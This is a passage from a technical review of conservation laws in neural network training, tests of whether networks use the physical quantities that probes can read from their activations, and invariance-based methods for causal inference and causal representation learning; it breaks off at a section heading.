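Each head in a transformer's attention layer uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, to convert a token's vector into a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them, and two more matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what that information is. In *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré show that gradient flow conserves every entry of W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ and W_VW_Vᵀ − W_OW_Oᵀ. For a layer with one head, they prove there are no other independent conservation laws. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, don't change the block's conservation laws because they don't affect how the output depends on the weights.

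*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to layers with several heads and to other components of recent language models.

| Component | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer with GELU or SiLU activation | Nothing |
| SwiGLU unit | Squared length of its output weights minus that of its linear input weights |
| Queries and keys in one attention head | W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ |
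| Queries and keys with rotary position encoding | Squared size of the query weights minus that of the key weights, for each pair of coordinates |
| Router that chooses between expert subnetworks | Sum of the experts' routing weights |

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU, but doubling their input does not exactly double their output, so they lack ReLU's rescaling symmetry. SwiGLU multiplies a SiLU unit by a linear one, and the linear part restores the symmetry. Rotary encoding marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key, which leaves far fewer ways to change the weights without changing the function. For a head with 128 coordinates, it reduces the number of query–key conservation laws from 8,256 to 64.

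Nguyen and Montúfar found and filled a gap in the proof that the list for several heads is complete. They also extended the result to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

Most of the evidence that these laws hold approximately comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of data at each step. Marcotte and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay bounded, the expected drift in the conserved quantities is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. The drift followed this pattern when they trained an image classifier, though they tracked it for only 50 steps. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in vision transformers and in language models based on the Qwen-3 design. In Nguyen and Montúfar's longer run on a language model, some conserved quantities drifted further as training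 continued.

Common training methods also break the laws outright. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, makes w₁² − w₂² decay exponentially towards zero. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. For a simplified version of Adam, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that two-layer linear networks and attention layers have no conservation laws, except for the two-weight network, which conserves |w₁| − |w₂|. A language model trained with Adam and weight decay therefore need not conserve any of the quantities in the table.

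### Laws that depend on symmetric data

The conservation laws described so far hold for every dataset. A symmetric dataset restricts the directions in which training can push the weights, so it might allow more laws. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) shows that whether it does depends on the loss.

One of their examples is the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, trained with squared error. For unrestricted data it has no conservation laws, because the data can push the three weights in any direction. Now suppose that every training example also appears with its inputs shifted cyclically, to (x₃, x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃, x₁), and with the same label. The best predictions then come from three equal weights. During training, the differences between the weights all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay constant. One resulting law is

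(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃) = constant

If the weights start at (5, 2, 2), for example, this ratio is 1. If they later reach (5, 3.5, 3.5), their average has risen from 3 to 4 and their differences have halved, but the ratio is still 1. Galley and colleagues tested this with four random examples and their shifted copies, and the ratio stayed constant to almost numerical precision for 150 steps. When they left out the shifted copies, it changed substantially.

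They prove that, for a class of losses that includes the logistic loss, a finite symmetry group adds no conservation laws for almost all starting weights. Averaging the squared error over the shifted copies leaves only a few numbers that affect training, so the weights can no longer move in some directions. The logistic loss contains infinitely many powers of the network's output, which keep the effects of the copies distinct.

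### Whether conserved weights reveal what a network learned

The conserved value of a network's weights is much less informative than the energy of a pendulum. Pendulums with different energies behave differently. For example, one may swing back and forth while another turns over the top. The two-weight networks that end at (2, 1) and (√2, √2) have conserved values of 3 and 0, but both compute f(x) = 2x. The conserved value depends only on where the weights lie along a direction in which the loss is flat. And if a conservation law holds for every dataset, its value is fixed before training starts, so it can't contain anything the network learned from the data.

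However, the value can influence which function the network learns. Marcotte and colleagues describe conservation laws as a weak form of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In the two-weight network, let p = w₂w₁ and C = w₁² − w₂². Under gradient flow, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −g(w₁² + w₂²) = −g√(C² + 4p²)

A network with a larger |C| therefore learns faster from the same gradient. This affects which solution training reaches when several fit the data. For example, suppose the model p₁x₁ + p₂x₂, where each coefficient is the product of its own two weights, is trained on one example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 2. Any coefficients that add up to 2 fit this example. If both start at zero with equal positive values of C, training gives (1, 1). If their values of C are instead 3 and 1, the coefficients grow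 in the ratio 3 to 1 and end at (1.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, 0), the first solution gives 1 and the second gives 1.5.

Nguyen and Montúfar show that when some symmetries have no matching conservation law, the initial values of the conserved quantities do not determine exactly which solution training reaches, but they can still determine some of its properties. For example, in a two-layer linear network that learns to scale its input, these values determine how strongly each weight matrix stretches different directions.

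Conserved values can therefore help explain why training arrived at one solution instead of another. To learn what that solution computes, a researcher still has to examine the function itself, in this example the coefficients p₁ and p₂.

### Angles that depend on the choice of weights

Function-preserving changes to the weights also limit what researchers can conclude from a network's activations. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about the function a model computes must remain true under any change to the weights that preserves that function. Otherwise, the claim is about one particular setting of the weights.

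The main example is the angle between two keys in an attention head without rotary encoding. For any invertible matrix Λ, replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves every dot product between a query and a key unchanged. For instance, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, and their dot products with the query (2, 3) are 2 and 5. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every query by 10 changes the keys to (1, 0) and (1, 10), which are about 84° apart, and the query to (2, 0.3). The dot products are still 2 and 5, so the model's outputs are the same, and the angle between the keys is therefore not a property of the function the model computes.

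Rotary encoding allows fewer changes, but one can still rescale each pair of coordinates by a different amount, which is enough to change the angles. None of these changes affects the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so they give no reason to distrust angles measured there.

The problem matters in practice for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they point out that it could discard different tokens in two models that otherwise compute the same function. They suggest comparing keys instead by the average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the model's queries q, which measures how much swapping one key for the other would change the dot products. With the single query above, this average is 9 both before and after the rescaling.

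They also list which common measurements survive different changes to the activations:

| Change to the activations | Examples of what it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Number of independent directions, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation or reflection, with uniform scaling | Angles, cosine similarity, leading principal components |
| Rotation or reflection only | Lengths, distances, size of an intervention |

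A quantity conserved over time remains conserved under any invertible map of the hidden state. If C(h) stays constant as the hidden state h changes, and new weights turn h into h′ = Ah, then C(A⁻¹h′) is also constant. But the map may affect a method for finding that quantity. Bao's search begins by keeping the 12 directions of greatest variance, and stretching some directions more than others could change which ones it keeps, if the architecture allows such a change. An invertible map of the circle of months preserves their order around the loop but can turn the circle into an ellipse.

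Training returns a single set of weights, so the angles in that network are real facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this objection, but they regard such angles as properties of the weights together with the training procedure. Anyone who wants to generalise from these angles has to show that they are stable across training runs.

The conservation laws suggest when this might happen. If a head's query and key weights start close to zero, gradient flow keeps W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ almost equal. If they were exactly equal and had full rank, the only matrices Λ that would keep them equal are rotations and reflections, which do not change angles. The function and the starting condition would then determine the angles between keys. Training with Adam does not generally satisfy these laws, so this argument does not show that another training run with Adam would produce the same angles.

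## Testing whether a model uses the quantity it encodes

A successful probe leaves open whether a network uses the quantity it encodes, so researchers have developed stricter tests.

### Four criteria for use

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, proposed a standard for saying that a transformer uses a particular method. They look for the method's intermediate, a quantity that the method needs but that is neither an input nor an output. For example, a network might see several pairs of x and y related by y = wx and then predict y for a new x. If it does this by working out w, then w is its intermediate. They list four criteria:

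1. The hidden states encode the intermediate.
2. Models that encode it better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance in some hidden state.
4. Changing the encoded value changes the output as the method predicts.

They treat criteria 1 and 2 as correlational evidence, criterion 3 as weak causal evidence and criterion 4 as strong causal evidence. Criterion 4 is hard to meet even in simple cases. They trained 25 small transformers on the y = wx task and tried to change the encoded w. This worked in four, partly worked in five and failed in 16.

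They then trained transformers to predict the next position x and velocity v of an undamped harmonic oscillator. The frequency ω₀ and time step Δt differed between series, and the network had to infer them from earlier states. One candidate method is the matrix exponential, which is exact for any time step. It multiplies (x, v) by a matrix with rows (cos ω₀Δt, sin(ω₀Δt)/ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin ω₀Δt, cos ω₀Δt). With ω₀ = 1 and Δt = π/2, it takes (1, 0) to (0, −1), a quarter of a cycle later. A second candidate, a Taylor expansion, gives about (−0.23, −0.92) for the same step if it stops at the third power of Δt. The third, a linear multistep method, combines several earlier states and their rates of change.

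| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best encoding (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3. Most variance explained in a hidden state | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 4. Share of models that still beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For criterion 4, they replaced a hidden state with one reconstructed from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of 25 models still predicted better than guessing. They conclude that the transformers probably use this method, but don't rule out that they also use others. The evidence was much weaker for damped oscillators, where the matrix exponential's first three scores fell to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.16.

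The matrix stays constant along each series but differs between series, so it is a conserved quantity. The network also needs it to predict the next state, because position and velocity are not enough when the frequency is unknown. A network predicting a pendulum's motion does not need the energy if the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity never change, because position and velocity then determine the next state.

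### Overwriting the energy

Liao and Cao test whether networks use such quantities. They first fit a probe to predict a conserved quantity φ from the activations h(s) that the network produces for a state s. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction û. They then take a target state s and a donor state s′, and replace the target's component along û with the donor's:

h_new = h(s) + û (û · h(s′) − û · h(s))

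Everything perpendicular to û stays the same. The rest of the network runs on h_new for a single step, and the experimenters record the change Δg in one number computed from the output. They repeat this for many pairs of states and compute the transfer correlation

τ = correlation between Δg and φ(s′) − φ(s)

A τ near 1 means the output follows the donor's value, and a τ near 0 means the output has no linear relation to it.

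τ should be near zero for two controls: a probe fitted to shuffled values of φ, and a random direction. These controls are needed because almost any large disturbance changes a network's output. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, pushed a video-game model's activations along probe directions for the ball and the paddle. The predictions changed more as the pushes grew, with correlations of at least 0.96. But Zhang did not compare these pushes with random ones or check that the predicted ball moved in the right direction.

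Liao and Cao's main example is their pendulum network. They added a small network, called a head, that computes the turning point from the same frozen activations. They ran similar tests on other systems, including Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid-flow model with 158 million weights.

| System and quantity | Probe R² | τ for next state | τ for a target that depends on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
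| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force, angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Planetary orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

In every system, the probe could read the quantity, but overwriting it had almost no consistent effect on the predicted next state. Recurrent networks and transformers given a window of past pendulum states showed the same result, with a τ of +0.02.

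### Why the full state makes the energy redundant

After a short time Δt, a pendulum's angle is approximately θ + ωΔt and its angular velocity is approximately ω − g sin θ Δt. Neither formula contains the energy, which is a function of θ and ω and so can't improve a prediction that already uses both. Liao and Cao therefore call next-state prediction from the full state the worst case for finding a conserved quantity that a network uses.

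A network that instead received the angle, the energy and the direction of swing would have to use the energy to calculate the speed, √(2(E + g cos θ)), before it could predict anything. We should therefore expect the null result from a good predictor with complete information, and it doesn't show that networks generally ignore conserved quantities.

Interventions can work well on quantities that the output does depend on. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports an experiment on three models that generate video of a rolling ball. To generate the next frames, a model needs some information about which way the ball is moving. Pushing the activations along a probe direction for rightward motion reversed balls that would otherwise have rolled left. This worked more often than a text prompt asking for rightward motion, which succeeded for 30% of the videos in one model and at most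 4% in the other two.

### Quantities that are linear in the output

The test can also give a misleading positive result. Suppose a network's activations are the velocities (v₁, v₂) of two objects, each of mass 1, and its output copies them. The total momentum is v₁ + v₂, so the probe direction is (1, 1)/√2. If the target is (1, 2) and the donor is (4, 3), the interchange produces (3, 4). The output's total momentum rises from 3 to 7, the donor's value, although the network never adds the velocities. Momentum is a weighted sum of the outputs, so changing it by moving the activations along the probe direction also changes the outputs.

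Liao and Cao treat such quantities as a separate, confounded category, but their figures for momentum are hard to interpret. For two masses on a spring, they report τ = −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere give −0.69. The copying example would also produce a positive correlation, and they do not explain why theirs is negative.

In a further experiment, which they regard as their cleanest control, they trained the system to output asinh(P), a nonlinear function of the momentum P, and τ became +0.60. This changed the task from predicting velocities to computing a function of the momentum, which a network can't do without information about the momentum. The experiment therefore changed more than the algebra of the output, which they argue was the only change.

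In Poseidon-B, the layer's distance from the output also mattered. The flow's total horizontal velocity is linear in the model's output, yet its τ was only +0.06 in the middle of the network. In a layer near the output, its τ rose to +0.36, while the τ for kinetic energy stayed close to zero. The many nonlinear layers after the middle presumably break the simple relation between the probe direction and the output.

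### What the positive result is about

The high τ for the pendulum's turning point applies to the new head, not the original forward pass. Liao and Cao trained this head to output a quantity that depends only on the energy, so changing the encoded energy is expected to change its output. The result shows that the probe direction carries information another computation can use, but not that the original network would ever use the energy.

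*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a network trained on simulated data from the IceCube neutrino detector. One of the network's features is active for bright events with little noise. Removing it changed the error in the neutrino's estimated direction by 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated features did. The researchers then trained a second head on the same frozen activations to predict the size of that error. Removing the feature raised this head's prediction by roughly a third. They conclude that "represented but not used" describes a representation together with a particular head, rather than the feature alone.

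For a wave on a 32-point grid, Liao and Cao's main table compares results from two different networks. It lists a probe R² of 0.99 for the wave's energy, from a network trained to output the energy, next to a τ of 0.00 for next-state prediction. In the network that predicts the next state, the R² was only 0.13, so the results don't show a network encoding the energy well without using it. The energy depends on squares of the wave's values, so a nonlinear probe might still recover it from activations that encode the wave.

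### How the test can miss real use

Overwriting one direction may leave other copies of the same information intact. Liao and Cao varied the width of pendulum networks. The heads of these networks output a quantity that depends on energy, so the networks certainly depended on energy.

| Hidden width | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
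| τ | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

They attribute the decline in wider networks to redundancy and call their positive values lower bounds. The same reasoning weakens their null results, because a network can have a low τ and still depend on the quantity. A more conservative version of their estimate also gives a lower value for the pendulum's turning point, +0.17 instead of +0.97, though still clearly above zero. They partly address the redundancy problem by overwriting up to 16 directions at once in the pendulum's next-state network, which again had no more effect than overwriting random directions.

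The probe may also have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens. If one describes the activations by their principal components, a probe's weight on each component is

weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance of the component + penalty)

Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and a second has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component, which hardly varies. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

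Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a language model. They replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe direction with another person's, as Liao and Cao do, and compared the decade the model then predicted with the second person's. With an unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A suitably penalised probe on the same activations reduced it to 7.1. In a smaller transformer, the unpenalised probe was more accurate than the penalised one even on new data, yet changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect.

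Liao and Cao did use a penalty, but it may have been too weak if they chose it for decoding accuracy. Their turning-point result is somewhat reassuring because the same direction strongly affected the new head. But that head was also trained to extract the energy as accurately as possible, so it may rely on the same low-variance components as the probe.

Changing a model's activations along probe directions may not control its output, even when another intervention does. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a transformer to predict one-dimensional views of two moving discs. Their probes read the discs' positions accurately, but moving the activations along the probe directions did not move the predicted discs correctly. They then fitted a map from the discs' positions and velocities to the activations. Overwriting a whole layer with this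 map's output did control the next frame.

Another problem is that τ keeps the sign of each change. Suppose a network uses the energy, and a pendulum is passing its lowest point at speed 1, while the donor's energy corresponds to a speed of 2. If the pendulum is moving right, the predicted velocity rises from 1 to 2, and if it is moving left, the predicted velocity falls from −1 to −2. The energy increases equally in both cases, but the velocity changes have opposite signs and cancel over many pairs. Liao and Cao compute τ for next-state prediction from one output coordinate. If that coordinate is the angular velocity, and the data contain equal numbers of swings in both directions, τ would be near zero whether or not the network used the energy. Measuring the size of each change without its sign would avoid this. The comparison target, the maximum angle of a swing, doesn't have this problem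 because it is always positive.

### Predicting which models fail on new data

Liao and Cao define the deployment gap as τ for the target that depends on the quantity minus τ for the network's own prediction. They computed it for twelve models trained on a task that allows a shortcut, meaning a pattern that works on the training data but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve. Six models had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on data unlike their training data, while the other six had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. The correlation between the gap and this accuracy was 0.97 across all twelve.

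The experiment demonstrates well that a successful probe can't distinguish models that will generalise from models that will not. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models form two tight groups. Any measure that separated the groups would correlate strongly with accuracy, so the result is closer to one comparison than to twelve. Liao and Cao do not describe the task, and it is unclear whether the two groups were trained differently.

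Liao and Cao also interpret the gap inconsistently. They take the pendulum's gap of 0.98 to show that the network encodes the energy without using it, but for the twelve models they take a large gap to show that a model does use the quantity. Anyone applying the measure should report the two values of τ separately.

### Energy in a language model's forecasts

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for a representation of energy in Qwen3-14B, a language model with no task-specific training. Their prompt described three masses in a line, joined by springs, and listed their positions at 32 to 512 successive time steps. The model then forecast the third mass's position for another 32 steps, while the experimenters supplied the true positions of the other two. Its forecasts improved as the prompt grew longer.

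Song and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before each forecast and correlated each one with the system's energy. The activations correlated with kinetic and potential energy. These correlations were strongest in the middle layers and increased with prompt length. As a control, they ran 500 simulated systems to collect 20 in which the forecast failed badly. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy were weaker in these failures than in 20 successful forecasts. However, the failed forecasts had mostly collapsed to a nearly constant position, so other kinds of failure might give different results.

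The evidence is weaker for total energy, the quantity that is conserved. It doesn't change within a trajectory, so 20 trajectories supply only 20 different values. The model has 5,120 activations per layer, and Song and colleagues report the 30 strongest correlations. If the activations were independent of one another and steady within each trajectory, these 30 would reach about 0.6 or more by chance. Song and colleagues compare the energy with random numbers of similar size, but this is a fair baseline only if each trajectory keeps a single random number throughout, which they do not specify. The positions also can't fully determine the energy, because doubling every mass and every spring's stiffness doubles the energy but leaves the motion unchanged.

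To test whether the model uses these activations, they multiplied each one by the gradient of the forecast's log-probability with respect to it. This estimates how much the log-probability would change if the activation grew or shrank by a small fraction. They then grouped the activations by their correlation with energy. In successful forecasts, groups with higher correlations tended to have more influence, especially in the middle layers. In failed forecasts, correlation and influence were almost unrelated.

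This analysis measures the influence of activations, so it does not show that the model uses the energy itself. An activation that correlates with energy may also encode the oscillation's amplitude, and the model may need only the amplitude. The estimate also applies only to very small changes, and a change in log-probability does not show that the forecast moved towards a more energetic motion. Song and colleagues say only that the activations may play a causal role. They did not steer the model because they considered it unclear how to construct a direction for a continuous physical quantity.

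Their results for position also suggest caution, because this method can evidently miss a quantity that a model uses. The relation between correlation and influence was close to zero for position, which they interpret as the model passively reflecting its input, but a good forecast has to depend on recent positions. An interchange between prompts with different energies would be a more direct test.

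### Why correcting the energy can still help

Bao improved a video model's long predictions by repeatedly correcting its drifting energy. This is compatible with the energy having no effect on the next predicted state, because an error in the energy can make a prediction worse even if the network never uses the energy.

A network might predict a harmonic oscillator's motion by rotating its state (x, v) correctly but also stretching it by 1% at every step. It calculates the new position and velocity directly from the old ones. After 50 steps, the amplitude is 64% too large. Rescaling the state to its original energy at every step would remove this error. The correction works by improving the position and velocity, which the network uses. The experimenter, not the network, supplies the knowledge that the energy should stay constant.

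The two interventions also change different things. Liao and Cao change the component along the energy direction and keep everything perpendicular to it. This can produce activations that match no real pendulum, such as a high encoded energy with the angle and velocity of a slow swing. A network that relies on the angle and velocity can be unaffected by the mismatch. Bao moves the hidden state towards a level set of the recovered quantity, which probably changes the encoded angle and velocity as well.

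In Bao's models, the smallest displacements of the hidden state that Bao tried also grew, reaching about six times their original size after 40 predicted steps. Neither study applied both tests to the same network, and the networks differ greatly. Bao's model had to infer the velocity from video, while Liao and Cao's pendulum network received it directly.

An experimenter can combine the approaches by changing the hidden state once and then letting the model run. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does this with a model of two colliding objects. Liu and Chen changed the model's hidden state along four directions to represent a new velocity for one object. Over the next 12 steps, the model's predictions followed the path that the new velocity should produce. However, the training data included such altered trajectories.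 The procedure also failed its controls when Liu and Chen tried to change positions. Energy would be harder to test this way, because many states share the same energy.

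## What invariance can prove about causal variables

Interventions on a network show which of its activations affect the output, but not which variables in the world are causes. According to an old argument, invariance can reveal causes, but this is a different invariance from the one that defines a conserved quantity. A pendulum's energy stays constant only while nobody touches the pendulum, whereas the relation between a cause and its effect should hold even when someone interferes with the cause.

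### Relations that survive interference

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) calls a relation autonomous if it holds for some parts of a system whatever happens to the others. In a car, the laws of thermodynamics and friction are autonomous in this sense. A test on a flat, dry road can also establish a precise relation between throttle position and top speed, which is enough for driving the car. But that relation reveals nothing about how the car works, and it can fail if any working part changes.

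A relation that has always held need not be autonomous, because it may have held only because nothing disturbed it. Haavelmo adds that a relation derived by combining others is never more autonomous than they are, and is usually less so. For example, the conservation of a pendulum's energy is derived from the rules for how its angle and angular velocity change. Friction changes the rule for the angular velocity, so energy is no longer conserved, but the rule for the angle still holds.

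One set of autonomous relations implies infinitely many derived ones. Haavelmo argues that an economist cannot tell the autonomous relations from the derived ones by logic alone, and has to know something about the real mechanisms.

### Finding the causes of an observed target

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (*Causal inference using invariant prediction*, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. It needs measurements of a target Y and its possible causes in at least two environments, such as before and after an intervention. The researcher does not need to know which variables the intervention affected, as long as it did not act on Y directly.

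The method looks for sets of variables that predict Y with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

For example, suppose that X causes Y and Y causes W:

Y = X + noise and W = Y + noise

X and both noise terms have variance 1 in the first environment. In the second, an intervention raises the variance of X to 4. The best linear predictions of Y are as follows.

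| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | No |
| X | X, error variance 1 | X, error variance 1 | Yes |
| W | 0.67W, error variance 0.67 | 0.83W, error variance 0.83 | No |
| X and W | 0.5X + 0.5W, error variance 0.5 | 0.5X + 0.5W, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

W alone predicts Y more accurately than X does in both environments, but its coefficient differs between them because W is an effect of Y. X and W together also form an invariant set, so invariance doesn't exclude W completely. The method therefore returns only the variables that belong to every invariant set, here only X.

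Suppose each statistical test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time. The set of direct causes then passes its test with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, it contains every variable common to all the accepted sets, so this rule selects only direct causes.

The method can still miss causes. With only one environment, even the empty set is invariant, so the method returns nothing. For linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening separately on each variable other than Y, setting it to a value different from its usual mean, is enough to find all the direct causes of Y. One environment that changes the noise in all those variables at once is also enough.

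The researchers applied the method to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, although the experimenters had not knocked it out. Once the researchers took the activity of another gene, YPL273W, into account, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, but the method would return it only if every other invariant set also contained it.

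The guarantee depends on its assumptions. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out that it is difficult to check a causal discovery method's output using only the data from the problem at hand.

The inference works because someone has already measured the causes as separate variables, so the method only has to choose among a finite number of sets of variables. Even then, redundant variables can make it fail. Suppose the target is the highest angle of a pendulum's swing and the candidates are its present energy, angle and angular velocity. A nonlinear version of the method would find that the target can be predicted in every environment from the energy alone, or from the angle and angular velocity together. These sets share no variable, so the method would return nothing. Networks often store the same information in many activations, which would cause the same problem.

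### When the causes are hidden

A network trained on video receives pixels instead of a list of possible causes. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, asked whether invariance can recover the causes from such data. In their setting, hidden variables Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) include the causes of a target Y. The researcher observes Y and a transformation of the hidden variables, X = g(Z), such as a picture. The function g is unknown but loses no information.

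The conditions are very favourable because the data are unlimited and the environments include interventions that set the hidden variables to any combination of values. The aim is to find the predictor of Y whose mean squared error in its worst environment is as small as possible.

If Z were observed, this criterion would have only one solution, the true causal function f. Any other function differs from f at some value of Z, and its error is larger in the environment where an intervention sets Z to that value. If Z is hidden, the predictor needs an encoder that recovers Z from X, followed by f. The best overall predictor is still unique, but the way it divides into an encoder and a function is not. For any invertible transformation Ψ,

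f(g⁻¹(X)) = f(Ψ⁻¹(Ψ(g⁻¹(X))))

The encoder on the right outputs Ψ(Z) instead of Z, and the function that follows it undoes Ψ before applying f. Both versions give the same prediction for every picture in every environment, so comparing predictions cannot show which one contains the true variables. Weight changes that preserve a network's function create the same ambiguity.

One might hope to remove it by requiring f to be simple, but Bing and colleagues prove that even a linear f is not enough. Suppose that

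Y = Z₁ + noise

and that Z₂ has no effect on Y. An encoder can then output (Z₁, Z₂³) instead of (Z₁, Z₂). When Z = (5, 2), for instance, it outputs (5, 8), and the prediction is the first number, 5, in either case. The encoder could also output (Z₁, Z₂ + Z₁²), which mixes the two variables but still allows one to recover both. The predictor remains linear because it ignores the second number.

The problem remains even when Y depends on Z₂. If Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + noise, an encoder can output the sum of Z₁ and Z₂ and the cube of their difference. Predicting Y fixes the sum but not the individual variables. In general, one linear target constrains one direction among the d hidden variables and leaves the other d − 1 unconstrained.

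A model can still predict Y correctly under every one of these interventions without representing the causes separately. The theorem concerns only the evidence from predicting Y. The interventions also change the distribution of the pictures, and other methods use those changes. Bing and colleagues conclude that invariance needs further assumptions, and suggest studying a linear g together with the assumption that few variables interact.

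### Identifying what observations share

Invariance can do more if it constrains the encoder's output directly. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) considers sets of observations whose hidden states have something in common. Two sensors may record the same object at the same moment, for example, or a variable may have the same distribution in two experiments.

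Let A be the block of hidden variables concerned, and z_A their values. An invariance property is a function ι that extracts what the observations share. Two hidden states z and z̃ are invariant on the block if

ι(z_A) = ι(z̃_A)

ι returns the block's values when they are exactly the same in both observations, and the block's distribution when only the distribution is the same.

The definition also requires the agreement to break whenever a representation depends on a variable outside the block. Otherwise, an encoder could mix in other variables undetected. Yao and colleagues give the example of an ι that indicates only whether z₁ is positive. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive in two states, then z₁ + z₂ is positive in both. An encoder that outputs the sum therefore passes the test, although it has not isolated z₁.

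Their theorem places two constraints on an encoder. Part of its output must have the same value of ι for all observations that share the property, which excludes variables outside the block. That part must also retain all the information about the block. It then equals h(z_A), where h is a smooth invertible function, a result called block identifiability. If the block contains two variables, for example, that part may consist of their sum and difference, but it cannot depend on a third variable.

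The researcher has to know in advance which observations share a property and, in the basic version, how many variables the block contains. If several properties hold for different blocks, the encoder can identify all the blocks at once. If a block contains only one variable, the encoder recovers that variable up to an invertible function.

Variables outside the blocks generally remain unidentified. Suppose z₁ is shared and z₂ is not. An encoder can output z₁ and z₂ − z₁. No information is lost, because a decoder can add the two outputs to recover z₂, but the second output is still a mixture of both variables. Yao and colleagues argue that the remaining variables can be identified if they are independent of the block and the encoder is invertible. However, this encoder meets both conditions when z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the claim needs another condition, such as requiring the two parts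 of the encoder's output to be independent.

### Why a shared property need not be causal

Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing results on recovering hidden causal variables are special cases of their theorem. Many of those results rely on interventions. To test whether the interventions themselves matter, they designed a change to the data that makes no causal sense, which they call a "nintervention".

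The experiment used a simulated chain in which z₁ affects z₂ and z₂ affects z₃. In a real intervention on z₂, its new value would affect z₃. In the nintervention, z₂ received a new distribution but z₃ still followed the old value of z₂, so the distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same. An encoder was trained on a nonlinear mixture of the three variables, and two of its outputs were required to have the same distribution before and after the change.

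Those outputs predicted z₁ with an R² of 0.863 and z₃ with an R² of 0.872, but z₂ with an R² of only 0.065. The experiment was small, with three replacement distributions for z₂, and the recovery was imperfect. Still, the results support the theorem's implication that a method can find these variables because their distributions are invariant, whether or not a genuine intervention is responsible.

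Learning how the variables affect one another is harder. In the results that Yao and colleagues review, the researcher must first identify each variable separately, not just a block of variables. Finding the direction of each causal link then requires causal assumptions, for example that the data include suitable interventions on every variable, or that each effect has a particular mathematical form. Interventions that weaken the influence of a variable's causes without removing it generally show which variables are upstream of others but not which links are direct.

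Invariance can still help with causal questions when the causal information comes from another source. Yao and colleagues analysed videos of ants from an experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes grooming. The exposure supplied the causal comparison, and they used invariance to improve the measurement of grooming. They trained a classifier to recognise grooming and penalised it for being more accurate in some experiments than in others. In one test, the penalty reduced the bias in the estimated effect of the chemical from 100% of the true effect to 20%. Too strong a penalty made the results worse.

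### Conserved quantities as a shared block

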